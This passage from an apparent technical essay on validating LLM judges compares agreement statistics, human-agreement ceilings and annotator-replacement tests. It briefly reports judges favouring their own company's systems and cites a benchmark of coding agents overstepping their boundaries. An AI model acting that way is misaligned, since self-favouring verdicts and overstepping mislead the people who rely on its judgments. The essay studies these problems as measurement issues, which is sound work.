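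Correcting for chance also matters less than it appears to in some comparisons. Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 of their judges on MT-Bench, and they recommend kappa as the headline figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51. But if chance agreement is about one third, as they estimate, that raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.77, so chance explains only about 8 of the 34 points. Most of the rest probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people marked as ties.

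### The dispute over kappa

Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers as well as on the judge. In the following table, the legal judge's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, and only the accuracy of the system it grades changes.

| | System right 50% of the time | 72% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90.9% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Scott's pi | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
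| F1, wrong answers as positive class | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Youden's J | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Error in the reported score | −5.9 points | −9.9 points | −14.1 points |

Kappa falls because chance agreement rises from 50% to 78% as wrong answers become rare, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that many researchers interpret kappa on a scale by Landis and Koch, who acknowledged that its cut-offs were arbitrary. On that scale, the same judge would be "almost perfect" for the weakest system, "substantial" for the middle one and "fair" for the strongest. Delgado and Tibau (2019) show in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* that with unbalanced classes, a worse classifier can get a higher kappa than a better one.

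When one category is very rare, kappa can drop below zero even when raters mostly agree. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, Gemini-3-Flash as judge had a kappa of 0.85 on improper file reading but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rarer violations. The paper attributes the negative values to this rarity, since agreement was high.

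That explanation is arithmetically correct, but the judge may still be at fault. Suppose a judge and a human each flag a different response out of 100. They agree on 98% of the responses, chance agreement is 98.02%, and kappa is −0.01. If the human is right, the judge has missed the only violation and raised one false alarm, so J is also −0.01. A value near zero fairly describes a judge that found no real violations, although one missed violation is far too little evidence to conclude that it would never find any.

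Statisticians have argued about this for decades. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarises two positions. Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, as if raters had made every one at random. Kraemer and colleagues defend kappa's low values, arguing that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike.

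Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on the kappa paradox, gives a formula for this term that reduces to 2p(1 − p) for two categories and an average acceptance rate p. The term cannot exceed 0.5 and shrinks as one category becomes rare, whereas kappa's grows. AC1 is therefore 0.79 for the legal judge and 0.82 if the graded system is right 95% of the time.

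AC1 avoids the sudden drop but creates a worse problem for validating judges. A judge that accepts every answer from the system that is right 95% of the time gets an AC1 of 0.95, above the legal judge's 0.82, even though its kappa and J are both 0. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke's argument that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being estimated rather than fixing kappa.

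Current practice is divided over kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because its validation sets are deliberately unbalanced, and reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK instead. With two categories, PABAK is 2 × agreement − 1, so it adds no information to raw agreement. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tests judges of replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, prefers kappa to F1 on the grounds that kappa handles imbalance well. Kappa does give no credit for always choosing the common category, but imbalance still affects its value.

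Kappa is also a problem for the legal table because the cell for the judge's false acceptances is nearly empty, at 0.9%. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), which compared agreement statistics on a million two-by-two tables, found that kappa varies too much when one cell is nearly empty because one rater is more lenient than the other.

### What Youden's J preserves

J has a direct interpretation when a judge compares systems. The observed score is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers that it accepts:

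p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ) = (1 − q0) + J × θ.

For the legal judge, this gives 0.032 + 0.818 × 0.720 = 0.621. If one system's true accuracy is 10 points above another's, the judge's scores for them will differ by 8.2 points on average. This difference is proportional to J, so it would be the full 10 points if J were 1 and zero if J were 0.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) use this relationship in *Balanced Accuracy* to argue that researchers should choose judges by J or, equivalently, by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1) / 2. Both measures treat the two classes alike and do not change with the mix of right and wrong answers. In the paper's example from safety testing, two judges looked for policy violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which were real violations. The paper's comparison leaves out kappa, but it can be calculated from the published counts.

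| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 75.9% | 56.6% |
| Harmless responses passed | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| Percent agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| F1, violations as positive class | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Reported violation rate (true rate 8.3%) | 19.6% | 11.6% |

Judge B scores higher on agreement, F1 and kappa, while judge A scores higher on J. Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge, but their example doesn't fully support this. Judge A preserves more of a true difference between two models, but its scores are noisier. The standard error of a score from n responses is 0.397/√n for A and 0.320/√n for B. Dividing each judge's J by the numerator of its standard error gives 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B, so with equal numbers of responses the two judges would detect a small difference about equally well. Judge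 B's uncorrected violation rate is also much closer to the true rate.

The paper's simulations favour balanced accuracy on average. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking five models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for percent agreement and 61.7% for F1. But the simulation drew each judge's error rates at random from 0% to 100%, which makes half the judges worse than guessing. A metric that reliably avoids such judges has a larger advantage in the simulation than it would among judges that anyone would seriously consider.

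J also requires enough answers of each kind. Its standard error is

√(q1(1 − q1)/n1 + q0(1 − q0)/n0),

where n1 and n0 are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers in the calibration set. With 100 of each, the legal judge's J would have a standard error of 0.04. With 190 correct and 10 incorrect, this rises to 0.06, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the ten incorrect answers. The expected value of J doesn't depend on the mix, but the reliability of the estimate does.

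### The right score and the right order

The formula for p also shows how a judge can rank systems correctly while getting every score wrong. If J is positive and the judge has the same error rates for every system, a system with a higher true accuracy will have a higher expected score.

In 2024, Thakur and colleagues found this pattern on their 400 trivia questions. The rule that accepts any answer containing a reference scored all nine systems between 10 and 21.5 points too low, and its agreement with people was weak (a pi of 0.64). Yet its ranking of the systems had a reported rank correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, where 1 means an identical order. As a judge, Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored every system 5 to 18 points too high, with a pi of 0.66 and a reported rank correlation of 0.98. The scores in their table imply somewhat lower correlations, about 0.98 for the rule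 and 0.93 for Mistral 7B, but these are still high.

The systems in that study were fairly easy to rank because their true accuracies ranged from 56% to 91.5%. An error of a few points that affects some systems more than others would often preserve such a ranking, but it could easily reverse the order of two systems two points apart.

The study also reports that judges with more than 90% agreement could be more than 10 points off. These figures cannot describe the same set of answers, because disagreement on fewer than 10% of answers changes the score by less than 10 points. They could both be true if 90% is a judge's average over the nine systems and the 10-point error is for only one of them. As a judge, Llama 3.1 8B was within 4.25 points of the human score for eight systems but 14 points too high for the ninth, the chat version of Llama-2 13B. A single agreement figure for all systems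 would hide this difference.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that pi predicts score errors better than percent agreement does, and that judges with a pi above 0.80 were within about 5 points of the human score. Their table also contains exceptions to this, such as Llama 3.1 70B, which had a pi of 0.88 but scored the same Llama-2 system 8.25 points too high.

More recent evidence shows that a judge with weak agreement doesn't always produce a good ranking. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five current models judge 4,000 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. They compared the judges' rankings of nine systems with the users' ranking. Nine systems form 36 pairs, and the last column below is calculated from the reported rank correlations.

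| Judge | Kappa with user votes | Same verdict in three runs | Pairs of systems in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 100% | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 94.2% | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 84.5% | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 86.8% | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 80.7% | 15 of 36 |

Han and Kim had predicted that agreement would be low but the rankings would hold up, and the second part was wrong. On the 23 pairs where the users' preference was statistically clear, Haiku and Flash-Lite each chose the users' favourite 22 times. Luna reached a clear conclusion on only 14 pairs and matched the users on seven.

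A larger sample might not have corrected Luna's ranking. Random errors average out over many verdicts, but Luna favoured Anthropic's systems much more strongly than the users did. Its errors depended on which system it was judging, which violates the condition that makes J useful for comparisons. Most of the other judges also favoured some companies' systems, and three of them favoured their own company's.

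These kappas measure agreement with one user's preference, which other users might not share, rather than correctness. The sample also excluded tie votes, although the judges could still declare ties. The study therefore doesn't show that Luna would rank systems badly on questions with settled answers, but it does show that researchers can't assume a judge with poor agreement will rank systems well just because earlier ones did.

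A judge can rank systems correctly and still understate or overstate the differences between them. A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts with constant error rates can only shrink differences, because J cannot exceed 1, but a judge that gives ratings can exaggerate them. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), an LLM judge and a human rated program code before and after a language model had improved its readability. Both nearly always preferred the improved code, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the improvement reported by the judge was 2.8 times as large as the human's. The study had one human rater and 20 pairs of programs, so it cannot establish whether the judge or the human was closer to the truth.

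### Consistent judges can be wrong

A judge's agreement with itself is easy to measure because it requires no labels, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are correct. A judge that always chose the first reply, whatever the replies said, would be perfectly consistent. In Han and Kim's study, Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on every repeated comparison, yet its kappa with the users was only 0.30. Norman and colleagues found a clearer case in Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Its reliability on repeated comparisons was 0.992 out of 1, the highest of the 16 judges they tested this way. But it also had the strongest preference for replies in a particular position, and its kappa was only 0.29 on JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness.

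In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) examined another kind of consistency, which psychologists use to evaluate exams. He constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten statements, and each answer contained a random selection of them. He replaced most of the missing statements with plausible sentences on the same subject that did not satisfy the checklist. Because he constructed the answers this way, he knew the correct verdict on every statement.

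Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers against the lists, and 180 of its 210 replies were readable. In these, its total scores correlated at 0.921 with the true totals, and 4.72% of its verdicts on individual statements were wrong. Almost all the errors were in the answers' favor. The judge marked 10.4% of the missing statements as present, but rejected only 0.1% of those that were there. In one answer about refrigerators, for example, it gave credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned.

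On average, this leniency added 0.46 points to a score out of ten. Correlation can't reveal such an error, because it stays the same when every score rises by the same amount. Partly for this reason, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) adds a second test, based on kappa. Of its 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also reached the top tier on kappa.

Zhu then calculated KR-20, a standard measure of whether the items on a test are consistent with one another:

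KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²).

Here K is the number of checklist items, pⱼ is the share of answers that receive credit for item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The value is high when answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others too. It was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the true verdicts, so someone who interpreted 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have rated a perfect judge almost the same.

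The KR-20 formula has no term for the judge, so the judge's errors mix with real differences among the answers. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers varied in quality. Errors can also raise KR-20. Randomly scattered errors at Haiku's rates would have lowered it to about 0.47, but Haiku tended to make several errors in the same answer. This made the items look more consistent, so the near-perfect match with the true value was partly a coincidence.

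Comparing the judge with the true labels also showed that 25 of its 85 errors involved just five of the 130 checklist statements, so rewriting those five could remove a large share of the errors. Unreadable replies are a separate problem. With a pass mark of five out of ten, Haiku made the right pass-or-fail decision for 92.8% of the answers where its reply was readable, but for only 79.5% of all 210 answers if unreadable replies count as wrong.

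## How closely do judges match people, and is human agreement an upper limit?

A judge that matches people on 70% of answers may be good or bad, depending on how often people match each other. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) tested whether GPT-4o and five other models could stand in for human annotators. When sorting pairs of words into 16 types of relationship, GPT-4o chose the majority's label only 38% of the time but passed the test. Human annotators agreed with each other on 33% of the pairs. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o compared two conversations with chatbots, it matched the majority 68% of the time and failed, while human annotators agreed with each other 66% of the time.

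Noisy human labels limit how well any judge can score, but the limit is usually higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. Some judges have already exceeded the human agreement rate.

### Two comparisons with human experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, with tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. For the 220 public tasks, experts from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by AI systems. Each comparison took over an hour, so the team trained a model to make the same comparisons. The model agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

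The five-point gap looks larger after accounting for chance agreement. If ties are rare and each side wins about half the time, two graders choosing at random would agree on 50% of comparisons. The experts were 21 points above that level and the grader 16, so the grader's agreement above chance was about a quarter lower than the experts'. OpenAI doesn't regard the grader as a full substitute for experts, and doesn't provide automated results for all 220 tasks.

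Some of the experts' agreement may have little to do with the quality of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. If experts guessed the source and shared an opinion of it, they would have agreed more often.

Nvidia's *Judge's Verdict* concerns a task closer to ordinary benchmark grading. Three trained annotators compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. Each of the 54 LLM judges did the same with two prompts that presented the material in different orders, and its score was the average of the two grades. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.801, and five judges had a higher average kappa with the annotators.

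| Judge | Average kappa with the three annotators |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.812 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.811 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.806 |
| Bagel 34B | 0.804 |
| *Two people* | *0.801* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.768 |

These leads are small, and Mixtral 8x22B was one of the four models that wrote the answers, so it graded some of its own. The models are also old. But the result still shows that a judge can agree with people more than people agree with each other.

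The paper classes four of the five as "super-consistent" and 23 other judges, including GPT-4.5, as "human-like", according to how many standard deviations a judge's kappa lies from the human average. Three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is based on very little data. The super-consistent group also disappears if the cut-off for "human-like" is 1.5 standard deviations instead of 1. The paper leaves open whether super-consistent judges are more reliable or oversimplify difficult cases.

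A good result on this task is weak evidence of how well a judge will do on others. *Judge's Verdict* cites JUDGE-BENCH, a 2024 collection of 20 datasets on which agreement with people varied widely with the model, the type of data and the property the judge had to assess.

### How high the limit is

GDPval's figures can show where the limit lies. Leave ties aside, and suppose that a share p of all experts would prefer the more popular of two pieces of work. Two experts chosen at random agree with probability

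p² + (1 − p)².

The best possible judge always picks the more popular piece, so it agrees with a random expert with probability p. This is at least as high as the rate at which two experts agree, because the difference is (2p − 1)(1 − p), which can't be negative when p is at least one half. The two rates are equal only if experts are unanimous or evenly split.

The size of the gap depends on how disagreement is spread over the comparisons. If all comparisons are equally hard, an expert agreement of 71% means that p is 82.4%, which is also how often the best judge would agree with a single expert. If experts are instead unanimous on 42% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 58%, they also agree with each other 71% of the time (42% plus half of 58%). But the best judge then agrees with a single expert only 71% of the time, because no judge can do better than chance on an even split.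 Any other pattern gives a limit between these two. GDPval's grader, at 66%, is therefore 5 to 16 points below the best achievable figure.

OpenAI had three experts grade each piece of work. Three votes can't show whether the comparisons were closer to being all equally hard or to a mix in which experts were unanimous on some and evenly divided on the rest, because both patterns would produce a two-to-one split in 43.5% of cases. With four votes, a two-to-two split would occur in about 13% of cases under the first pattern and about 22% under the second. Estimating how much a judge could still improve therefore requires at least four ratings per answer for a sample of the answers.

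Combining several people's votes raises the limit. If all comparisons are equally hard and the experts' errors are independent, the majority of three experts picks the better piece 92% of the time. A perfect judge would match the majority that often, while a fourth expert would match it 77% of the time. A judge that scored 85% would therefore be better than a single expert.

For scores on a scale, the same reasoning leads to a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, the correction for attenuation. Random errors in two sets of scores weaken the correlation between them, and the formula estimates what the correlation would have been without those errors:

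corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the human scores).

Reliability here is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers. Setting the judge's reliability to 1 corrects for human error alone.

*Judge's Verdict* reports enough to work through an example. Its measures of agreement among the annotators put the reliability of one person's scores at about 0.79. The judges' correlations were with the average of three people, which is more reliable than one person's score. Its reliability is

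3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.919.

Even a judge that made no errors would correlate at only √0.919 = 0.958 with that average. Llama 3 70B had the highest correlation of any judge, 0.880, and correcting for the human errors raises it to 0.880 / 0.958 = 0.92. Those errors therefore explain about a third of the gap between 0.880 and a perfect correlation.

Based on the same figures, a fourth annotator as reliable as the others would correlate at √(0.79 × 0.919) = 0.852 with the average of the three. Twelve of the 54 judges had a higher correlation. The comparison slightly favours the judges, since each judge's score was an average of two grades and the annotator would have given only one.

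Spearman's correction assumes that the annotators make errors independently, and here they probably didn't. Nvidia trained them on the same model examples, required 80% accuracy in a trial of 350 tasks and held weekly evaluation sessions. Such training makes scores more consistent, but if the instructions contain a mistake, all the annotators will learn it. The formula treats a shared mistake as real signal, so the corrected figure estimates how well a judge would match the average of infinitely many people with the same training, not how often the judge is right.

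Testing whether a judge is more accurate than people requires answers that don't depend on the people in the comparison. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found such answers in one of the 20 datasets they used in *AltRA-Test*. That dataset, CIFAR-10H, consists of small photographs labelled by many people, and it includes the labels from the original collection. The average annotator matched the original label 94% of the time. Nine of 45 combinations of a model and a prompting method did at least as well. Naming what is in a photograph is easier than grading an essay, but the result is direct evidence that a model can be more accurate than the average person whose labels it is supposed to reproduce.

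### The Alternative Annotator Test

A judge can be useful without matching the consensus perfectly. It may only need to do as well as the person it would replace. Calderon and colleagues' Alternative Annotator Test checks this. It requires at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 examples.

Suppose that three experts and a judge each mark the same 100 answers as correct or incorrect. The test sets one expert aside and compares both that expert and the judge with the remaining two. For each answer, the judge's score is the share of the remaining experts who gave the same mark, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The expert who was set aside gets a score in the same way. (For ratings on a numerical scale, the score is the typical distance from the others' ratings instead.)

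The next step is to count how often the judge's score is at least as high as the expert's, and how often the expert's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both. With only two possible marks, most answers produce ties. The scores differ only when the remaining experts agree with each other but the judge and the left-out expert give different marks. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, only the judge matches the other two experts on 10, only the left-out expert matches them on 12, and the other 78 are ties. The judge then scores at least as high as the expert on 88% of answers, and the expert scores at least as high as the judge on 90%.

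The expert is two points ahead. The test subtracts a cost margin, ε, from the expert's figure, because a person's labels cost more than a model's. A paired t-test then checks whether the expert's lead is convincingly smaller than ε:

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n).

In this example, d is the expert's average lead, 0.02, n is 100, and s is 0.47, the standard deviation of the scores when each answer counts as +1 if the expert did better, −1 if the judge did, and 0 for a tie. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

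| Margin ε | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | −1.70 | 0.046 |
| 0.2 | −3.82 | 0.0001 |

The procedure then repeats these steps, setting aside each of the other experts in turn. Running several tests makes a lucky result more likely, so a standard correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, makes each test stricter. With three experts, the judge beats all of them if every p-value is below about 0.027. It beats two if the two smallest p-values are below about 0.018. The judge's winning rate, ω, is the share of annotators it beats, and it passes if ω is at least 0.5. If all three experts gave the results in the table, the judge would pass with the margin of 0.2 for experts and fail with the margin of 0.1 for crowd workers.

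The word "beats" is generous here, because a judge can pass while agreeing with the other experts less often than the left-out expert does. Suppose that, among the answers where the judge and the left-out expert differ and the other experts agree, the judge sides with the others on only 5 and the left-out expert does so on 15. The expert's lead is now 10 points, but with a margin of 0.2 the p-value is about 0.012. If the same happened with all three experts, the judge would pass with a winning rate of 100%, even though each expert had agreed with the others three times as often as the judge on those answers. A margin that allows for cost makes sense for someone deciding whether to pay for more labels. Someone who wants to know whether the judge is as accurate as an expert should set the margin to zero or close to it.

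A judge can fail the test without being worse than people, because it also fails when the data are too few or too noisy. On the word pairs, GPT-4o beat four of eight annotators, exactly the share it needed to pass. MT-Bench had only about two annotators per item on average, so leaving one out left only one person to compare with. GPT-4o beat none of the three annotators there, even though it matched the majority more often than it did on the word pairs.

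Calderon and colleagues compare judges by their average advantage probability, the share of answers on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out person, averaged over all annotators. GPT-4o scored 77% on MT-Bench and 73% on the word pairs. The measure doesn't depend on the margin, and adding examples makes it more precise without tending to raise or lower it.

They also prove that the ideal judge under their test would always give the majority's label, which guarantees an average advantage probability of 100%. For categorical labels, the proof has two cases. If the left-out person chose the majority's label, the judge ties. If the person chose another label, the majority's label has at least as many supporters among the others, so the judge can't do worse. A judge can therefore outperform every annotator in the group, which measures of simple agreement don't reveal. But the theorem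 also shows a limitation of the method, because when most annotators make the same mistake, a judge that repeats it gets full credit and a judge that gives the correct answer loses to them.

### Results with newer models

The 2025 results came from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets with at least one of the prompts. Omar and colleagues' study replaces those results with tests of 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video.

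The original test analyses each annotator separately, which doesn't work when hundreds of people have each labelled a few items. AltRA-Test, a modified version, ignores who gave which label. It draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and measures how much this changes the agreement among the labels. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters. The test is repeated 300 times, and the judge passes if agreement falls by no more than a set margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

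The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, which is one minus the agreement. For SummEval, a set of ratings of machine-written summaries, the human panel's agreement was 0.60, so a judge could lower it by at most 0.04. For a dataset on loneliness, human agreement was 0.90, so a judge could lower it by at most 0.01.

When prompted to reason step by step, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. The share rises to 47% if a judge passes when any of up to five prompting methods worked, but that figure is somewhat inflated because each judge gets several attempts. No single method that the team used with all the models got above 41%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one method. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, the same as Gemma 3 12B, a small open model.

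In 49 of the 71 passes, the panel agreed more after the judge replaced a person. These judges were probably closer to the shared view than a typical annotator was. But the results depended heavily on the task, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's show.

| Dataset | Agreement of three people | With one replaced by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Implied agreement of Gemini with one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
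| SummEval (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10H (photographs) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Flickr8k (image captions) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.06 | −0.07 |

The last column is an approximation. A mixed panel has one human-human pair and two human-judge pairs, and its agreement is roughly the average of the three. The panel figures therefore overstate how closely the judge matches people. On the loneliness data, the mixed panel's agreement was 0.57, but Gemini's agreement with any one person was only about 0.41, less than half the human figure. On persuasion, Gemini agreed with people no more than chance.

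The loneliness result is the most informative failure because people agreed almost perfectly, so noisy labels can't explain why every judge failed. Even the best judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, lowered the panel's agreement to 0.61. High human agreement shows that people can do a task consistently, but here the models hadn't learned to do it.

Low human agreement causes the opposite problem. When people hardly agree, replacing one of them with even a poor judge makes little difference. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, which rules out most of their datasets on preferences between AI outputs. In one dataset of speech preferences, agreement among the three people was 0.01, so a pass there would mean almost nothing.

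The test distinguished accurate judges from inaccurate ones where the team could check. On the CIFAR-10H photographs, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. In simulations with four possible labels, the pass rate for judges that made fewer errors than people was 88% with 100 items and 98% with 200, while the rate for judges that made more errors was below 5%. On the real datasets, a judge that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110 of them to pass.

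### When more than one rating is defensible

Annotators can disagree because some make mistakes or because they hold different views. In another of Omar and colleagues' simulations, a larger and a smaller group of annotators each had their own correct answer to every item. Judges that followed the larger group usually passed, but judges that followed the smaller one rarely did when the larger group dominated the panel. A pass therefore doesn't show that a judge represents everyone. The team suggests running the test separately for each group when the groups are known.

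A single person may also consider several ratings of the same item reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It occurs when an item lacks context or the instructions only vaguely define a property such as "toxic". Most studies still require each rater to choose one option.

Requiring raters to choose one label discards information. Suppose ten people rate a comment. Three consider it toxic, four consider it harmless, and three would accept either label. If those three must choose and do so at random, the expected split is 45% toxic and 55% harmless, so the comment's official label is "harmless". A judge that always chooses "toxic" when in doubt, but otherwise has the same views as the group, would call the comment toxic 60% of the time, because six of the ten people find that label acceptable.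 The validation study would count those answers as disagreements with the group.

More ratings of the same kind would not help, because the split of 45% to 55% would also result if nobody accepted both descriptions, or if everybody did and chose "toxic" 45% of the time. So the share of people who could accept "toxic" might be anything from 45% to 100%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, we can infer what raters consider acceptable from forced choices only if the instructions tell raters how to choose when they accept more than one option.

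Their alternative is to let raters select every option they consider reasonable, producing a response set. Whoever uses the judge can then decide how to treat the doubtful cases. For example, a moderator may want to remove any comment that many people could reasonably call toxic, while a researcher counting clear violations may leave it out.

To find out how much this matters, they took 11 existing rating tasks on properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, and had commercial models rate each item ten times in both formats. The models resolved doubtful cases very differently from one another. When rating the fluency of summaries, some models would also have accepted a positive rating in about 10% of the cases they rated negative, and others in 53%.

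The team then picked the best judge under each of several agreement measures and tested it on two practical tasks, filtering content and estimating how common a property is. In the final version of the study, with nine models, judges chosen by agreement on forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. In an earlier version, with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first for rating toxicity when the measure used forced choices. Mistral Small ranked second from last on that measure but first with response sets, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

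These results depend on an assumption about the human raters. The existing datasets contain only forced choices, so nobody knows which other options the raters would have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values for the chance that someone who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and based the range on what they had measured in the models. If people would accept both options less often than the models do, the true losses are smaller. When this chance was no more than about 20% to 30%, choosing judges by the best forced-choice measure worked nearly as well as choosing them by response sets. That measure, a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the full distribution of human ratings with the judge's. Kappa and percent agreement compare only the most common rating, and they did worse even when the chance was low.

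Tasks that appear to have settled answers are affected too. Without a marking rule, raters could reasonably accept or reject an underspecified answer such as "Edward" for Edward VI. Guerdan and colleagues recommend giving raters a rule for such cases wherever possible. Otherwise, they recommend adding an option such as "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever accepting and rejecting are both reasonable.

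When neither is possible, they recommend response sets, although selecting every acceptable option takes raters more effort than choosing one. For existing data with forced choices, asking people to rate about 100 items in both formats may be enough. In the team's experiments, a sample of this size was nearly as good for choosing a judge as collecting response sets for every item.

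## Does giving the judge a reference answer make it reliable?

A reference answer makes a judge far more accurate on questions it could not have answered itself. The judge no longer has to solve the problem before grading a solution. It only has to decide whether the solution agrees with the reference, which is usually much easier. But the verdict then depends on whether the reference is right and covers every acceptable answer, and on whether the judge actually uses it.

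### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much a reference answer helps a judge, using questions that are hard for models. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked solutions, spending about an hour on each. The team added the 40 MT-Bench questions on mathematics and reasoning after correcting their reference answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then served as judges. Because the experts had also marked the judges' own answers, the team could separate the questions each judge answered correctly from those it got wrong.

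The table shows Cohen's kappa with the experts when four of the judges had to pick the correct answer from a pair.

| Judge | Had it answered correctly? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
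| | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

If GPT-4o rarely declared a tie, a kappa of 0.16 means it chose correctly in about 58% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.83 means it did so in more than 90%. When judges marked one answer at a time, GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had got wrong was 0.16 without a reference and 0.81 with one written by an expert.

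Letting the judge write its own reference answer helps when it knows the answer and usually hurts when it doesn't. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes the same effect, in which a judge that is confident in a wrong answer uses it as the reference and penalises correct answers.

A model can also write the reference. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had an overall kappa of 0.69 when given experts' references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had checked. The difference is within the margin of error. But this works only for questions that some model can answer, so people still have to write references for the hardest ones.

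Whether the reference is correct matters much more than who wrote it. The team also edited the experts' references to reach a wrong result while keeping their style. With these, kappa fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 for no reference and 0.50 for a reference taken from an unrelated question. The judges rejected many correct answers because those answers didn't match the wrong reference. Sometimes, though, a judge detected the mistake in the reference and graded the answer correctly.

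### When the judge overrides the reference

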